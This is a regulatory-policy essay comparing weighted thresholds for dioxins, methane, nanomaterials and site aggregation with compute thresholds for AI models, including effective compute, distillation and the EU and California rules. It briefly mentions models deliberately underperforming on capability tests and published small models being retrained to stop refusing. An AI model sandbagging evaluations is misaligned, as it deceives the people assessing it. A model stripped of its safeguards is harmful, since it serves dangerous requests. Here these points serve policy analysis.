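A batch of waste might contain 2 grams of TCDD, 10 grams of a furan with a factor of 0.3 and 1,000 grams of OCDD, a dioxin with a factor of 0.0003. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted these factors in 2005, and the Seveso directive uses them. The batch would contain 1,012 grams of dioxins and furans, but its toxic equivalent would be only 2 + 3 + 0.3 = 5.3 grams. OCDD would make up 99% of the mass but contribute about 6% of the toxicity.

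The reporting threshold for the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) does not account for this difference. It is 0.1 gram for the combined mass of 17 compounds, so 0.1 gram of OCDD triggers a report just as 0.1 gram of TCDD does, though OCDD is more than 3,000 times less toxic according to the WHO factors.

Adding these compounds together is reasonable because they act in the same way. *Relative Effect Potency Estimates of Dioxin-like Activity*, a study of thyroid effects in adults, lists the prerequisites: the compounds must cause their toxic effects through one particular receptor in the body's cells, and those effects must add up. The weighting excludes harm that a compound does by another route.

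WHO panels published factors for people and other mammals in the 1990s and revised them in 2005 and 2022. *The 2022 world health organization reevaluation of human and mammalian toxic equivalency* (DeVito, Bokkers and colleagues, 2024) describes how the latest panel worked. Earlier panels had set the factors by expert judgement, and the 2005 panel rounded them to values about three times apart (0.1, 0.3, 1). The 2022 panel had almost twice as many datasets and used a statistical model that gave each factor a best estimate and a range of uncertainty. It kept the old factors for one group of PCBs because the data on that group were too limited.

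These revisions change the official toxicity of food even though the food itself stays the same. The German environment ministry's *New evaluation of toxicity equivalents for dioxins and dioxin-like compounds* reports that the 2005 factors lowered it by 10% to 20%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Update of the risk assessment of dioxins and dioxin-like PCBs* reports that the 2022 factors cut Europeans' estimated intake by a further 27% to 35%.

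But in the same 2026 assessment, EFSA reduced the tolerable weekly intake from 2 picograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.6, and every age group still exceeds it. The new limit comes from a study of rats exposed to TCDD alone. TCDD has a weight of 1 by definition, so revising the other factors would not change the limit.

Experts still disagree about the weights. EFSA wants factors that are more relevant to humans, because animal data may not apply to people. In the United States, EPA's *Documents for Recommended Toxicity Equivalency Factors for Human Health Risk Assessments* recommend the 2005 factors, so the same piece of fish can have two different official toxicity values.

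### Methane over 20 years or 100

Climate policy converts greenhouse gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The usual weight is the global warming potential, which is the heat a tonne of a gas traps over a chosen period divided by the heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide while it lasts. Its weight is lower over a longer period because most of it breaks down within a couple of decades, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries.

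A revised weight can bring a plant under a reporting duty even if its emissions haven't changed. EPA's greenhouse gas reporting rule has used a threshold of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year for many kinds of plant. Suppose a plant emits 19,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 200 tonnes of methane a year. When methane had a weight of 25, the plant's total was 19,500 + (200 × 25) = 24,500 tonnes, below the threshold. EPA's *Revisions and Confidentiality Determinations for Data Elements* (2024) updated the weights, raising methane's to 28. With the new weight, the plant's total is 25,100 tonnes, above the threshold.

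The weight changes as scientists learn more. Collins and Frame (2021), in *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis*, break down the change in methane's weight from 28.5 in the fifth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to 27.9 in the sixth. A new calculation of methane's heating effect, along with higher concentrations in the air, raised the figure to 35.2. Corrections for chemistry, methane's lifetime and other effects then brought it back down. The uncertainty is plus or minus 11, which is larger than any of these changes.

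Governments don't adopt each new figure as it appears. According to *Common metrics*, a history from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), countries had until the end of 2024 to start using the values from the fifth assessment, which dates from 2013. They will consider an update by 2028. The delay keeps national totals comparable, and because the values are so uncertain, it reduces accuracy only a little.

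The choice of period matters far more, and science can't settle it. New York's 2019 climate law used 20 years, which gave methane a weight of 84. In May 2026 the state switched to 100 years, and the weight should fall to 27.9 if the state follows the latest IPCC report. Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State’s Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) compares the state's 2023 emissions under the old accounting and under the UN's, which is close to the new one. The total drops 46%, from 354 million tonnes to 191 million. Only part of the drop comes from methane's weight, because the new law also leaves out emissions from producing and transporting imported fossil fuels. The change in accounting also raises the state's calculated reduction since 1990 from 14.8% to 24%.

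New York Focus (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had tried to change the accounting during budget talks in 2023 but gave up within days after climate groups objected. Both sides could find scientific support, because the IPCC recommends no single metric. The best one depends on the goal of the policy. A 20-year period suits a focus on warming in the next few decades, while a 100-year period suits a longer-term one.

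Some climate scientists would drop the fixed weight. Steady methane emissions add much less warming once the amount in the air levels off, while steady carbon dioxide emissions keep adding warming. A newer method, GWP*, therefore counts a new, permanent source of one tonne of methane a year as 108 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 20 years and as 6.75 tonnes a year after that. As Collins and Frame show, the fixed weight and GWP* both give a total of 2,700 tonnes over a century, but GWP* follows the warming more closely when methane emissions fall.

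### Pounds, toxicity and neighbours

The TRI publishes releases in pounds, which say little about harm. EPA therefore set up a working group to find an indicator that would also reflect hazard, exposure and population, EPA (2024) explains in its account of the method. The result was the Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators (RSEI) model. According to EPA's *Understanding RSEI Results*, an RSEI score is

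toxicity weight × estimated dose × number of people exposed.

The model also gives a simpler figure, RSEI hazard, which is pounds multiplied by the toxicity weight. EPA's *RSEI Toxicity Weights* lists weights from 0.02 to 1.4 billion, so the choice of weight can easily affect the result more than the number of pounds does.

Suppose plant A releases 10,000 pounds of a chemical with a potency weight of 5, and 200,000 people live nearby. Plant B releases 10 pounds of a chemical with a potency weight of 100,000, and 1,000 people live nearby. Plant A releases a thousand times as many pounds, but multiplying pounds by potency weight gives plant B a hazard score 20 times higher (1,000,000 against 50,000). If each neighbour's dose is the same small share of what the local plant releases, multiplying hazard by the number of neighbours makes plant A's score ten times higher than plant B's.

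EPA uses the scores to choose what to investigate and warns against drawing conclusions about risk from them alone. They would make an awkward legal threshold because a factory's score can rise when a developer builds houses next door, which the factory's owner could hardly plan for. Calculating the scores also requires data on how many pounds each site releases, and most of that data comes from the TRI, which uses plain thresholds to decide who reports.

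The toxicity weights cover only long-term effects on human health, and EPA bases each one on the effect that occurs at the lowest dose, regardless of how serious it is. For most categories of chemicals, such as nickel compounds, EPA assumes that a site released the most toxic form. These shortcuts seem acceptable for screening, but a company facing heavy obligations because of its score would have good reason to challenge them.

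### What a weight needs

Weighting works best when the substances it combines do the same kind of harm. Carbon dioxide and methane both trap heat, and dioxins all act through the same receptor. The Seveso directive uses separate sums for different kinds of harm, while RSEI combines cancer with other illnesses in a single score, which makes the score less meaningful.

The harms must also be additive. If two chemicals together do much more damage than the sum of what each does alone, fixed weights will give the wrong total. The weights must be measured against a reference that should stay the same, as a molecule of TCDD does. Someone also has to revise the weights when the evidence changes, preferably someone who doesn't have to pay when they rise.

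| Measure | What the weight compares | Measured against | Who revises the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | Heat trapped over a chosen period | Carbon dioxide | The IPCC calculates it, governments adopt it |
| Toxic equivalent | Effects through one receptor | TCDD | WHO expert panels |
| Seveso sum | Accident hazard, in three separate groups | Each substance's own threshold | EU legislators |
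| RSEI score | Long-term harm to human health | Other TRI chemicals | EPA |
| Effective compute | Performance on a chosen test | An older training method | Nobody |

### How effective compute works

Effective compute is

E = C × A,

where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the training method relative to a baseline. Suppose the baseline method needs 4 × 10^21 operations to reach a certain loss (prediction error) and a new method needs only 10^21. Then A is 4. A developer that uses the new method for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 2 × 10^26. The run is below the American states' threshold in raw compute and above it in effective compute.

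Developers can estimate A by training a series of small models with each method, plotting loss against compute for each, and measuring how far apart the curves are. Outsiders can fit a statistical model to the published results of many models if the developers have disclosed how much compute they used. Both approaches require extrapolation, because nobody will pay for a huge run with an outdated method just to measure its performance.

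Small errors in measured loss cause large errors in A. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. At that rate, a method that lowers loss by 5% has the same effect as multiplying compute by 0.95^(−20), or about 2.8. An error of only 1% in the measured loss would shift A by about 22%. That matters little when models differ by factors of ten, but it would give a developer near a threshold grounds to dispute which side its model falls on.

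Laboratories adopted the measure for their own safety policies. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's framework of the same year set the interval at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for sixfold. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the factor of four but tied it to automated tests in areas relevant to risk. All three companies have since rewritten their policies, so these figures may no longer apply.

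This use was sensible because a developer knows its own methods, and if it gets A somewhat wrong, it only runs its tests a little early or late. A law, however, would have to rely on the same figure to decide who has duties at all.

### The objections of Heim and Koessler

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators not use effective compute for now. One of their objections is that it tracks risk only as well as the performance test it is based on. If the test measures loss, effective compute is about as good a guide to risk as raw compute, though it looks more sophisticated. A test of real capabilities would be more relevant, but A would then be subject to the weaknesses of such tests, including sudden jumps in scores and deliberate underperformance.

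Researchers also disagree about when to measure. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Yet fine-tuning typically took only about 1% as much compute as the main training run. A model's value of A could therefore be much higher a month after its main training ends than on the day it ends.

Their objection that A is unknown before training, and hard to forecast, is less convincing for loss than for capabilities. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer could estimate a loss-based A before a large run, but would have much more trouble predicting whether the model could write a working cyberattack.

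The most serious problem is that A depends on the task. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, using methods that are twice as efficient as the baseline for general text, ten times as efficient for programming and no better for biology. The model's effective compute is 8 × 10^25 for general text, 4 × 10^26 for programming and 4 × 10^25 for biology, so a threshold of 10^26 would cover it only if the law used the programming figure. Methane also has more than one weight, but anyone can look both up. Only the developer has good data on A, and publishing it could show competitors how far its methods have advanced.

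### Measuring capability directly

A regulator could skip the calculation and score the finished model. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Its method resembles the statistics behind some school exams, where a correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale, as long as enough benchmarks overlap.

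Calculating such an index doesn't require C or A, so a developer can keep its methods secret. Anyone with access to the model can run the benchmarks. The index also reflects improvements from clever fine-tuning, which barely adds to raw compute.

But the index can't classify a model that doesn't exist yet, and outsiders can't score one that a company uses only internally. It also measures general ability rather than danger. If most of the benchmarks test mathematics and programming, a model that is unusually good at virology may get an ordinary score. The index therefore looks more useful as a second check on models that already exceed a compute threshold, much as RSEI scores depend on reports required by a threshold in pounds.

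### Would effective compute make a good weight?

A regulator could reasonably use a published training method as a fixed baseline for effective compute. The baseline would become harder to use as models grew, because comparisons would require extrapolating further and further.

It does worse on common harm, because A rises whether lower loss means better poetry or better malware. Additivity matters less than it does for chemicals, because a compute threshold normally applies to one model at a time. But the stages of training can interact. Fine-tuning may add a lot to a strong base model and almost nothing to a weak one, so giving each stage a fixed weight and adding them up could be badly wrong.

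No institution revises A, though a government could create one. The companies that institution would regulate hold much of the best evidence, a problem the WHO panels did not face. Heim and Koessler suggest that researchers might eventually develop a standard measure of AI performance, similar to GDP per capita, based on an agreed set of benchmarks.

Until then, a regulator could take a simpler approach from climate policy, where every plant uses the same weight for methane. It could publish one industry-wide estimate of A each year and divide the legal compute threshold by it. If typical methods became twice as efficient, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 5 × 10^25. Companies could still tell before training whether they were covered, and none would have to reveal its methods. The threshold would miss a developer with an exceptionally efficient new method, so the regulator would also need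 the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission already can.

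## Nanomaterials and other cases where a small quantity matters

The potency weights in the last section are set per substance, so a tonne of methane counts the same whichever plant emits it. This works only if every tonne of a substance behaves alike, but some solids behave differently as nanomaterials, which are particles of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on these materials. At the nanoscale, gold turns red or purple, and other solids become stronger or more reactive. A law that counts only kilograms treats a nanomaterial the same as a coarse powder of the same substance.

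### Mass, surface area and particle number

A solid reacts with its surroundings at its surface. A sphere of diameter D and density ρ has a surface of πD² and a mass of ρπD³/6, so

surface area per unit of mass = 6 / (ρD).

Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in most paint, has a density of 3.9 grams per cubic centimetre in one common crystal form. At that density, a gram of particles one micrometre (1,000 nanometres) across has a surface area of about 1.5 square metres, while a gram of particles 10 nanometres across has about 154 square metres. Ten kilograms of the finer powder therefore have the same surface area as a tonne of the coarser one, about 1.5 million square metres.

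The number of particles per gram rises even faster, with the cube of the reduction in diameter. The 10 kilograms of fine material therefore have a hundredth of the mass of the coarse tonne, the same surface area and 10,000 times as many particles. A regulator has to know which of these measures tracks harm.

### Which measure predicts harm

*Translational toxicology in setting occupational exposure limits for dusts and hazard classification* describes the best-known evidence that surface area matters, a 12-week experiment by Günter Oberdörster and colleagues. Rats breathed either nanostructured or ordinary pigment titanium dioxide, at nearly equal concentrations of 23.5 and 22.3 milligrams per cubic metre. Both powders clumped in the air into particles of about 0.7 to 0.8 micrometres, so they should have settled in the same parts of the lung. The researchers then measured how well macrophages,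 the cells that engulf and remove dust, cleared the lungs.

When the researchers plotted the loss of clearance against the surface area of the particles inside the macrophages, both powders fell on one dose-response curve. The mass and volume of dust in the lungs did not match the loss well. The finer powder did more damage per milligram because each milligram had more surface. Later experiments confirmed the result, and *Engineered nanomaterials*, a review of hazards and prevention, lists several other studies in which surface area was a better measure of dose than mass.

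Wittmaack (2006) disagreed. In *In Search of the Most Relevant Parameter for Quantifying Lung Inflammatory Response*, he reanalysed published data on rats and mice whose lungs had received titanium dioxide or one of six kinds of carbon nanoparticle. He found that particle number tended to predict inflammation best. Several measures worked well, but surface area calculated from particle size, as in the formula above, did not. Real particles are often rough, porous or stuck together, so a regulator who wanted to use surface area would probably need measurements of it.

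Oberdörster, Oberdörster and Oberdörster (2007), in *Concepts of Nanoparticle Dose Metric and Response Metric*, defended surface area as a dose metric but added that each material has its own dose-response curve, which depends on its chemistry, charge, coating and crystal structure. Nano-copper and nano-titanium dioxide would therefore give quite different results at the same surface area.

Experiments on rats support this. *Predictive value of in vitro assays depends on the mechanism of toxicity* summarises tests that compared metal oxides and other particles at equal surface-area doses. Copper and zinc oxides inflamed the lungs at the lowest dose, and nickel and cerium oxides at three times that dose. Titanium dioxide, carbon black and silica caused no significant inflammation. Shape also matters, and in October 2024 the EU classified multi-walled carbon tubes within set ranges of width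 and length as presumed human carcinogens.

Surface area therefore works well only for comparing fine and coarse particles of the same material. A threshold in square metres would still need a potency weight for each material, and companies would have to measure surface area, which isn't listed on invoices.

### How REACH overlooked nanomaterials

REACH had no specific rules for nanomaterials when the EU adopted it in 2006. The one-tonne threshold left out small producers, but the bigger gap involved producers above the threshold, because REACH identifies a substance by its chemistry and one registration covers all its physical forms. A company that made 5,000 tonnes of ordinary titanium dioxide and 20 tonnes of a nanoscale version could submit tests on the ordinary pigment without telling the authorities about the nanoscale version.

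Few companies used the dossiers' voluntary field for nanomaterials. By February 2012, companies had registered thousands of substances, but the Commission found only seven registrations with "nanomaterial" selected as the form of the substance. In April 2018, ECHA (2018) still described a "knowledge gap" about which registered substances companies were selling as nanomaterials, and in what quantities.

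The Commission closed part of this gap with *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881*, which has applied since 1 January 2020. It introduced the term "nanoform" for a form of a substance that meets the EU's definition of a nanomaterial. For each nanoform, a company must report the distribution of particle sizes, the shape and crystal structure, any surface treatment and the surface area. It must also show how the hazard data in the dossier apply to that nanoform. The regulation changed some tests too. For example, a company must normally test acute toxicity by inhalation instead of by mouth, unless people are unlikely to inhale the material.

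A company may group similar nanoforms and submit one set of data for them if it can justify the grouping. Without this option, every small change in coating could require its own tests.

The amendment kept the tonnage trigger, and the total across all forms of the substance determines which tests apply. A firm that makes only 900 kilograms of a nanoform still does not have to register. A firm that makes the same amount alongside 200 tonnes of ordinary pigment must provide data on the nanoform at the level for 100 tonnes or more, even though the nanoform's hazard is identical. The rule makes some sense because the second firm has more sales to pay for the tests, but it leaves specialist producers of small amounts outside the system.

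German authorities reviewed the new rules after five years, and the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026) summarises their findings. Some of the necessary test methods still don't exist or don't suit nanoforms. Companies often don't update old dossiers, and they find the grouping rules too complex to apply with confidence. ECHA has checked only a few of the dossiers that cover nanoforms. A customer that buys a coarse powder and turns it into a nanoform doesn't have to register the result. Germany sent the Commission proposals for revising REACH, but the Commission abandoned the revision in April 2026.

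### France and the United States ask for less, from more companies

France acted before the EU, opening its own register, R-Nano, in 2013. Reporting starts at 100 grams a year, a ten-thousandth of REACH's threshold. EPA's rule *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) has no minimum quantity, while the agency's regular survey of chemical production starts at 25,000 pounds for most chemicals.

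| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at | 100 grams a year | Any quantity |
| Who reports | Makers, importers and distributors | Makers, importers and processors, except companies with sales under $11 million a year |
| How often | Every year | Once for each distinct form |
| New safety tests | None | None |
| What came in | More than 52,000 declarations in 2013–2017 | 90 notifications by May 2025 |

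The first French reports covered 2012. More than 930 organisations filed 3,409 declarations for about 500,000 tonnes, in between 243 and 422 categories of substance, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. Santé publique France, the French public health agency, gives more recent totals of 300,000 to 400,000 tonnes a year in *Dispositif national EpiNano* (2025). The agency still doesn't know how many workers may be exposed to these materials.

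The French data are also poor. Distributors often import their supplier's declaration into their own, which copies any mistakes down the supply chain. Until 2022 companies could fill in some fields with "information unavailable". ANSES's *Procès-verbal du CES AP 2024-2028* (2025), the minutes of an expert committee at the agency that runs the register, cites an earlier finding that the register only partly traces nanomaterials. Researchers have still used the data to study workers' exposure, particularly to titanium dioxide in construction. The government can demand toxicity data from any company on the register, but by early 2026 it had never done so.

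Under the American rule, a company must report a material only if size gives it different properties and the company makes it at that size partly for those properties. Materials with less than 1% of their weight in nanoscale particles are exempt. A new version of a powder counts as a distinct form if it has a different shape or coating. It also counts if the maker changed the process to alter the material and both the average particle size and a property such as surface area changed by more than seven standard deviations, so ordinary variation between batches doesn't trigger a new report. For a powder with 50 square metres of surface per gram and a standard deviation of 5, the surface area would have to change by more than 35 square metres per gram.

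EPA expected the rule to cost industry $27.8 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that. Its 2020 *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* still forecast that 285 companies would respond each year. EPA then received 27 submissions in three years, according to a 2024 Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal of an Existing ICR Collection*. The agency cut its cost estimate to $69,197 a year, or about $7,700 per submission.

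The rule turned out to be cheap, partly because companies submitted so few reports. One innocent explanation is that EPA exempts materials it has already reviewed as new chemicals, and it has received almost 300 new-chemical notices for nanoscale materials since 2005. But some companies may have read the definition narrowly or never heard of the rule, and counting submissions can't distinguish between these explanations.

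### Does a very low limit catch too much?

The obvious objection to a 100-gram limit is that it catches thousands of harmless uses. Carbon black has strengthened car tyres for a century, and few people will inhale it once it is bound into rubber. If every such use required the REACH tests, companies would spend large sums and use many animals to test materials that pose little risk, and some would stop making useful products in small amounts.

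This is a strong argument against a low threshold for testing, but a much weaker one against a low threshold for reporting. A regulator can set a lower threshold for a light duty than for a heavy one. EPA does roughly this by having companies report existing nanomaterials once, using information they already have, while new chemicals at the nanoscale go through full review. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists the conditions the agency has set after such reviews, including protective equipment, limits on releases and new tests. The report costs thousands of dollars, and EPA imposes the heavier duties only where it has looked at the material and found a reason for them.

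The French experience suggests, however, that a light duty is justified only if someone uses the information to decide where the heavy one should apply. France has collected declarations for more than a decade without asking any company for toxicity data, so its register is more useful for recording nanomaterials than for selecting which ones need closer scrutiny.

### Small AI models with large abilities

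Compute thresholds can miss small but capable models for a similar reason. Developers most commonly make such models by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The larger "teacher" model answers many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and the smaller "student" learns to produce similar answers. The student needs much less training because it learns from clean worked examples instead of having to find the same patterns in raw text.

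In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published six small models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large reasoning model, R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems from a demanding American school mathematics competition. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released as its leading model eight months earlier, solved 9.3%.

Other measurements from 2025 show the same trend. Stanford University's AI Index compared the smallest models able to score above 60% on a broad test of academic knowledge. In 2022 the smallest was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. By the usual rule of thumb, training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations and training Phi-3-mini about 7.5 × 10^22, so the newer model falls below even the EU's indicative figure of 10^23. Epoch AI estimated in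 August 2025 that a single high-end gaming chip could run open models as good as the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that lag still holds, such a chip can now run open models as good as the best from early 2026.

Narrow tests exaggerate how much a small model can do. In November 2025 the Chinese social media company Weibo released VibeThinker, another model with 1.5 billion parameters, after spending about $7,800 on the final stages of training. It slightly outscored R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, but trailed it by more than 20 percentage points on graduate-level science questions. Small models seem to learn methods of reasoning more easily than broad knowledge, which takes many parameters to store.

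The trend will probably continue. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks and letting it compute for longer before it answers. Developers can apply both to small models. The report also found that more compute in initial training continues to help, so size still matters at the frontier.

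Specialised models can be smaller still. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind model that greatly improved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is less than a thirtieth of the lower threshold that the revoked US order set for biological models.

### Where the likeness to nanomaterials ends

The closest parallel with AI is the customer who turns a coarse powder into a nanoform. REACH puts the registration duty on the original maker and does not cover the customer's conversion. Similarly, a company can distil a model that someone else trained and stay far below every compute threshold that applied to the original model.

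A nanomaterial can be dangerous in ways that its coarse form is not, whereas a distilled model mostly reproduces abilities that its teacher already had. If the teacher exceeded a compute threshold, its developer may already have tested it for those abilities, so a threshold that misses distilled models leaves a smaller gap than it first appears to. Specialised models are the greater worry, because a small model for designing proteins may do things that no tested general model can.

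This is only partly reassuring, because a large model's safeguards don't automatically pass to smaller models trained from it. A developer can monitor a large model on its own servers and refuse dangerous requests. Once somebody publishes a small model with similar capabilities, anyone can run it on a home computer and retrain it to stop refusing. Copying a published model also costs almost nothing, so a single model can reach millions of people, whereas ten kilograms of a nanomaterial can expose only a limited number.

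Measurement is also harder for AI. Anyone who knows the diameter and density of a material's particles can roughly calculate the surface area of a kilogram of it, and particles can't shrink much below a nanometre, which limits how misleading a measurement by mass can be. No formula gives a model's abilities from its size, and nobody knows how small a capable model can get.

Lowering the compute threshold far enough to catch every capable small model would therefore be a mistake. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, many of them slight variations on others, and most are of little concern, like carbon black in a tyre. The American nanomaterial rule is a better pattern because it depends on the maker's purpose rather than on quantity. A comparable AI rule could require developers to file a short notice whenever they train a model specifically to design biological sequences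 or find software vulnerabilities, regardless of how much compute they use. Most notices would need no follow-up, but an official would have to read them and be able to order tests of the few models that looked dangerous.

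## What is added together: companies, sites and later modifications

A threshold cannot be applied until the law specifies what to add up, over what period and for whom. Suppose two sister companies in the EU each import 0.9 tonnes of the same solvent in a year. Neither has to register it under REACH. If their parent merged them, the combined company would import 1.8 tonnes and would have to register, even if the solvent and the customers stayed the same.

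### The legal entity and the calendar year in REACH

REACH (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, 2006) sets its tonnages "per manufacturer or importer". ECHA interprets this as each legal entity, meaning a person or company that can hold rights and duties in its own name. A subsidiary's tonnage therefore counts separately from its parent's, but a branch office's imports count towards the head office's total because the branch is not a separate legal entity. A company with several plants adds up their output, however far apart they are.

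The threshold applies to the total for each calendar year, so a company that imports 0.9 tonnes in December and another 0.9 tonnes in January stays below it in both years.

A company must also count the substance in any mixtures it imports. Suppose it imports 4 tonnes of a paint containing 10% solvent, 6 tonnes of one containing 5%, and 2 tonnes of one whose safety sheet lists only a range of 10% to 20%. The first two contain 0.7 tonnes of solvent in total, and the third contains between 0.2 and 0.4 tonnes. ECHA tells companies to use the top of the range if they have no more precise figure, so the total is 1.1 tonnes and the company must register. Separate rules cover substances in finished articles.

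Quantities sold for exempt uses do not count toward the total. In one of ECHA's examples, a company makes 120 tonnes of magnesium hydroxide and sells 70 tonnes for medicines, which are covered by a separate law. Only the other 50 tonnes count, so the company needs the data required for the 10 to 100 tonne band.

Counting each company separately also matters in the higher bands. Two sister companies that make 60 tonnes each are both in the 10 to 100 tonne band, while a single company making 120 tonnes would have to propose the long-term studies in Annex IX. Companies that register the same substance must normally submit their hazard data jointly, but each only has to contribute to the data its own band requires.

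Adding up quantities by legal entity is convenient because a company knows how much it buys and makes, and an inspector knows which company to fine. However, who owns a solvent has no effect on how much of it reaches people.

### The site in American law

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) does nearly the opposite and counts by facility, meaning everything on one site, or on adjoining sites, under common ownership or control. Sister companies that share a site add their quantities together, but a company with plants in two towns counts each plant separately. If each plant processes 20,000 pounds of a chemical, the company files nothing on the 40,000 pounds. This suits a law meant to inform people living near a plant.

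The TRI also leaves out small concentrations, except for PBT chemicals and PFAS. Under this de minimis exemption, a plant that processes 4 million pounds of a resin containing 0.9% of an ordinary listed chemical can leave out all 36,000 pounds of the chemical it handles. A plant that processes 2.4 million pounds of a resin containing 1.1% must report, even though it handles only 26,400 pounds of the chemical. The exemption exists because suppliers' safety sheets often omit ingredients below the exemption's cutoffs, so a customer may not know about them. REACH has no such general exemption for mixtures, but importers of polymers can ignore any building block that makes up less than 2% of the polymer's weight.

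American air law uses a third unit, the stationary source. According to National Law Review, activities count as one source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are under common control, and are on contiguous or adjacent properties. Regulators then add up what the whole source could emit in a year. Without such a test, a company could divide a refinery into small "plants" on paper and avoid the stricter permits for major sources.

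Each part of the test is open to argument. In 2018 EPA narrowed the meaning of "common control" in a letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and a neighbouring company that planned to process its gas. Control now means the power to dictate decisions that affect whether air pollution rules apply to the other business or whether it complies with them. Mutual commercial dependence is not enough.

### Summit Petroleum and the meaning of "adjacent"

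The best-known dispute over adjacency concerned a Michigan plant where Summit Petroleum removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Summit also owned the wells that supplied the plant, but not the land in between. The wells were spread across 43 square miles. According to Justia's *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2012), the nearest was 500 feet from the plant and the farthest was eight miles away.

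The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons of regulated pollutants a year, and the threshold for a major source was 100 tons. Each well and flare could emit less. Seyfarth's *Plants Must Actually be "Adjacent" to Constitute a Single Source* (2012) points out that neither the plant nor the wells would be a major source alone, but together they would be. The case therefore depended on whether they counted as a single source.

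In September 2009 EPA decided that the plant and wells were one source. According to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit vacates EPA aggregation of gas facilities as illogical*, the agency reasoned that it had never set a maximum distance for adjacency, that the facilities depended on each other, and that together they made a single product. On 7 August 2012 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the decision, with one judge dissenting. It held that "adjacent" refers to physical closeness and sent the case back to EPA to consider only the distances.

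EPA then said it would follow the ruling only within the Sixth Circuit (Bumpers and Williams, 2013, *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on Oil and Gas Aggregation under CAA*). So the same layout of wells could count as one source in Pennsylvania and several in Ohio. Another appeals court struck down that policy in 2014 because EPA's own regulations required it to treat regions consistently.

In 2016, EPA defined "adjacent" for oil and gas equipment. Under the rule, quoted in Winston & Strawn's *EPA Finalizes Source Determination Rule for Oil and Gas Sector* (2016), equipment is adjacent if it is on the same surface site, or on sites within a quarter mile of each other that share equipment, such as storage tanks. According to Pillsbury's *EPA charts middle path*, the agency had also considered judging case by case how closely operations work together. Under the final rule, EPA could count Summit's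 nearest well with the plant if the two shared equipment, but not one eight miles away.

EPA's original reading was closer to how a gas field works, since the plant had no purpose without its wells. But an operator could not have known in advance how much interdependence would lead EPA to count the plant and wells together. The quarter-mile rule is cruder, but anyone can apply it with a map before building.

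### Compute adds up by model

The AI laws count compute for each model, not for each company or site.

| Law | What it adds up | Period | Whose quantities count together |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | One substance, including its share of mixtures | Calendar year | All sites of one legal entity, but not its sister companies |
| Toxics Release Inventory | One chemical, separately for each type of activity | Calendar year | One site under common control, but not the company's other sites |
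| US air permits | What a source could emit of a pollutant | One year | Adjacent sites under common control in the same industry |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Compute that adds to one model's capabilities | The model's whole life | The provider and anyone working on its behalf |
| California SB 53 | Training compute for one model, including later changes | No limit | One "person"; affiliates count only towards revenue |

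A company could therefore train ten separate models with 9 × 10^24 operations each, or 9 × 10^25 in total, without triggering the EU's 10^25 presumption.

For any one model, though, the count never resets. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its main training run, and any later changes the provider makes are part of the same model. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and then improves it in five rounds of 5 × 10^23 each. The total reaches 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission even though the model has been on sale for months.

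This broad idea of a model can also benefit a developer. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to a model's whole lifecycle. A developer that kept improving an old model would therefore keep the later deadline, while a competitor that trained a new one would have had to comply at once.

A new main training run normally starts a new count. But if the developer begins with an existing model's parameters, or merges several models, it must include the compute used to produce the earlier model or models.

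### Failed runs, synthetic data and distillation

Under the EU's rules, a developer comparing a model with the 10^23 figure counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10^25 figure, the developer counts all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

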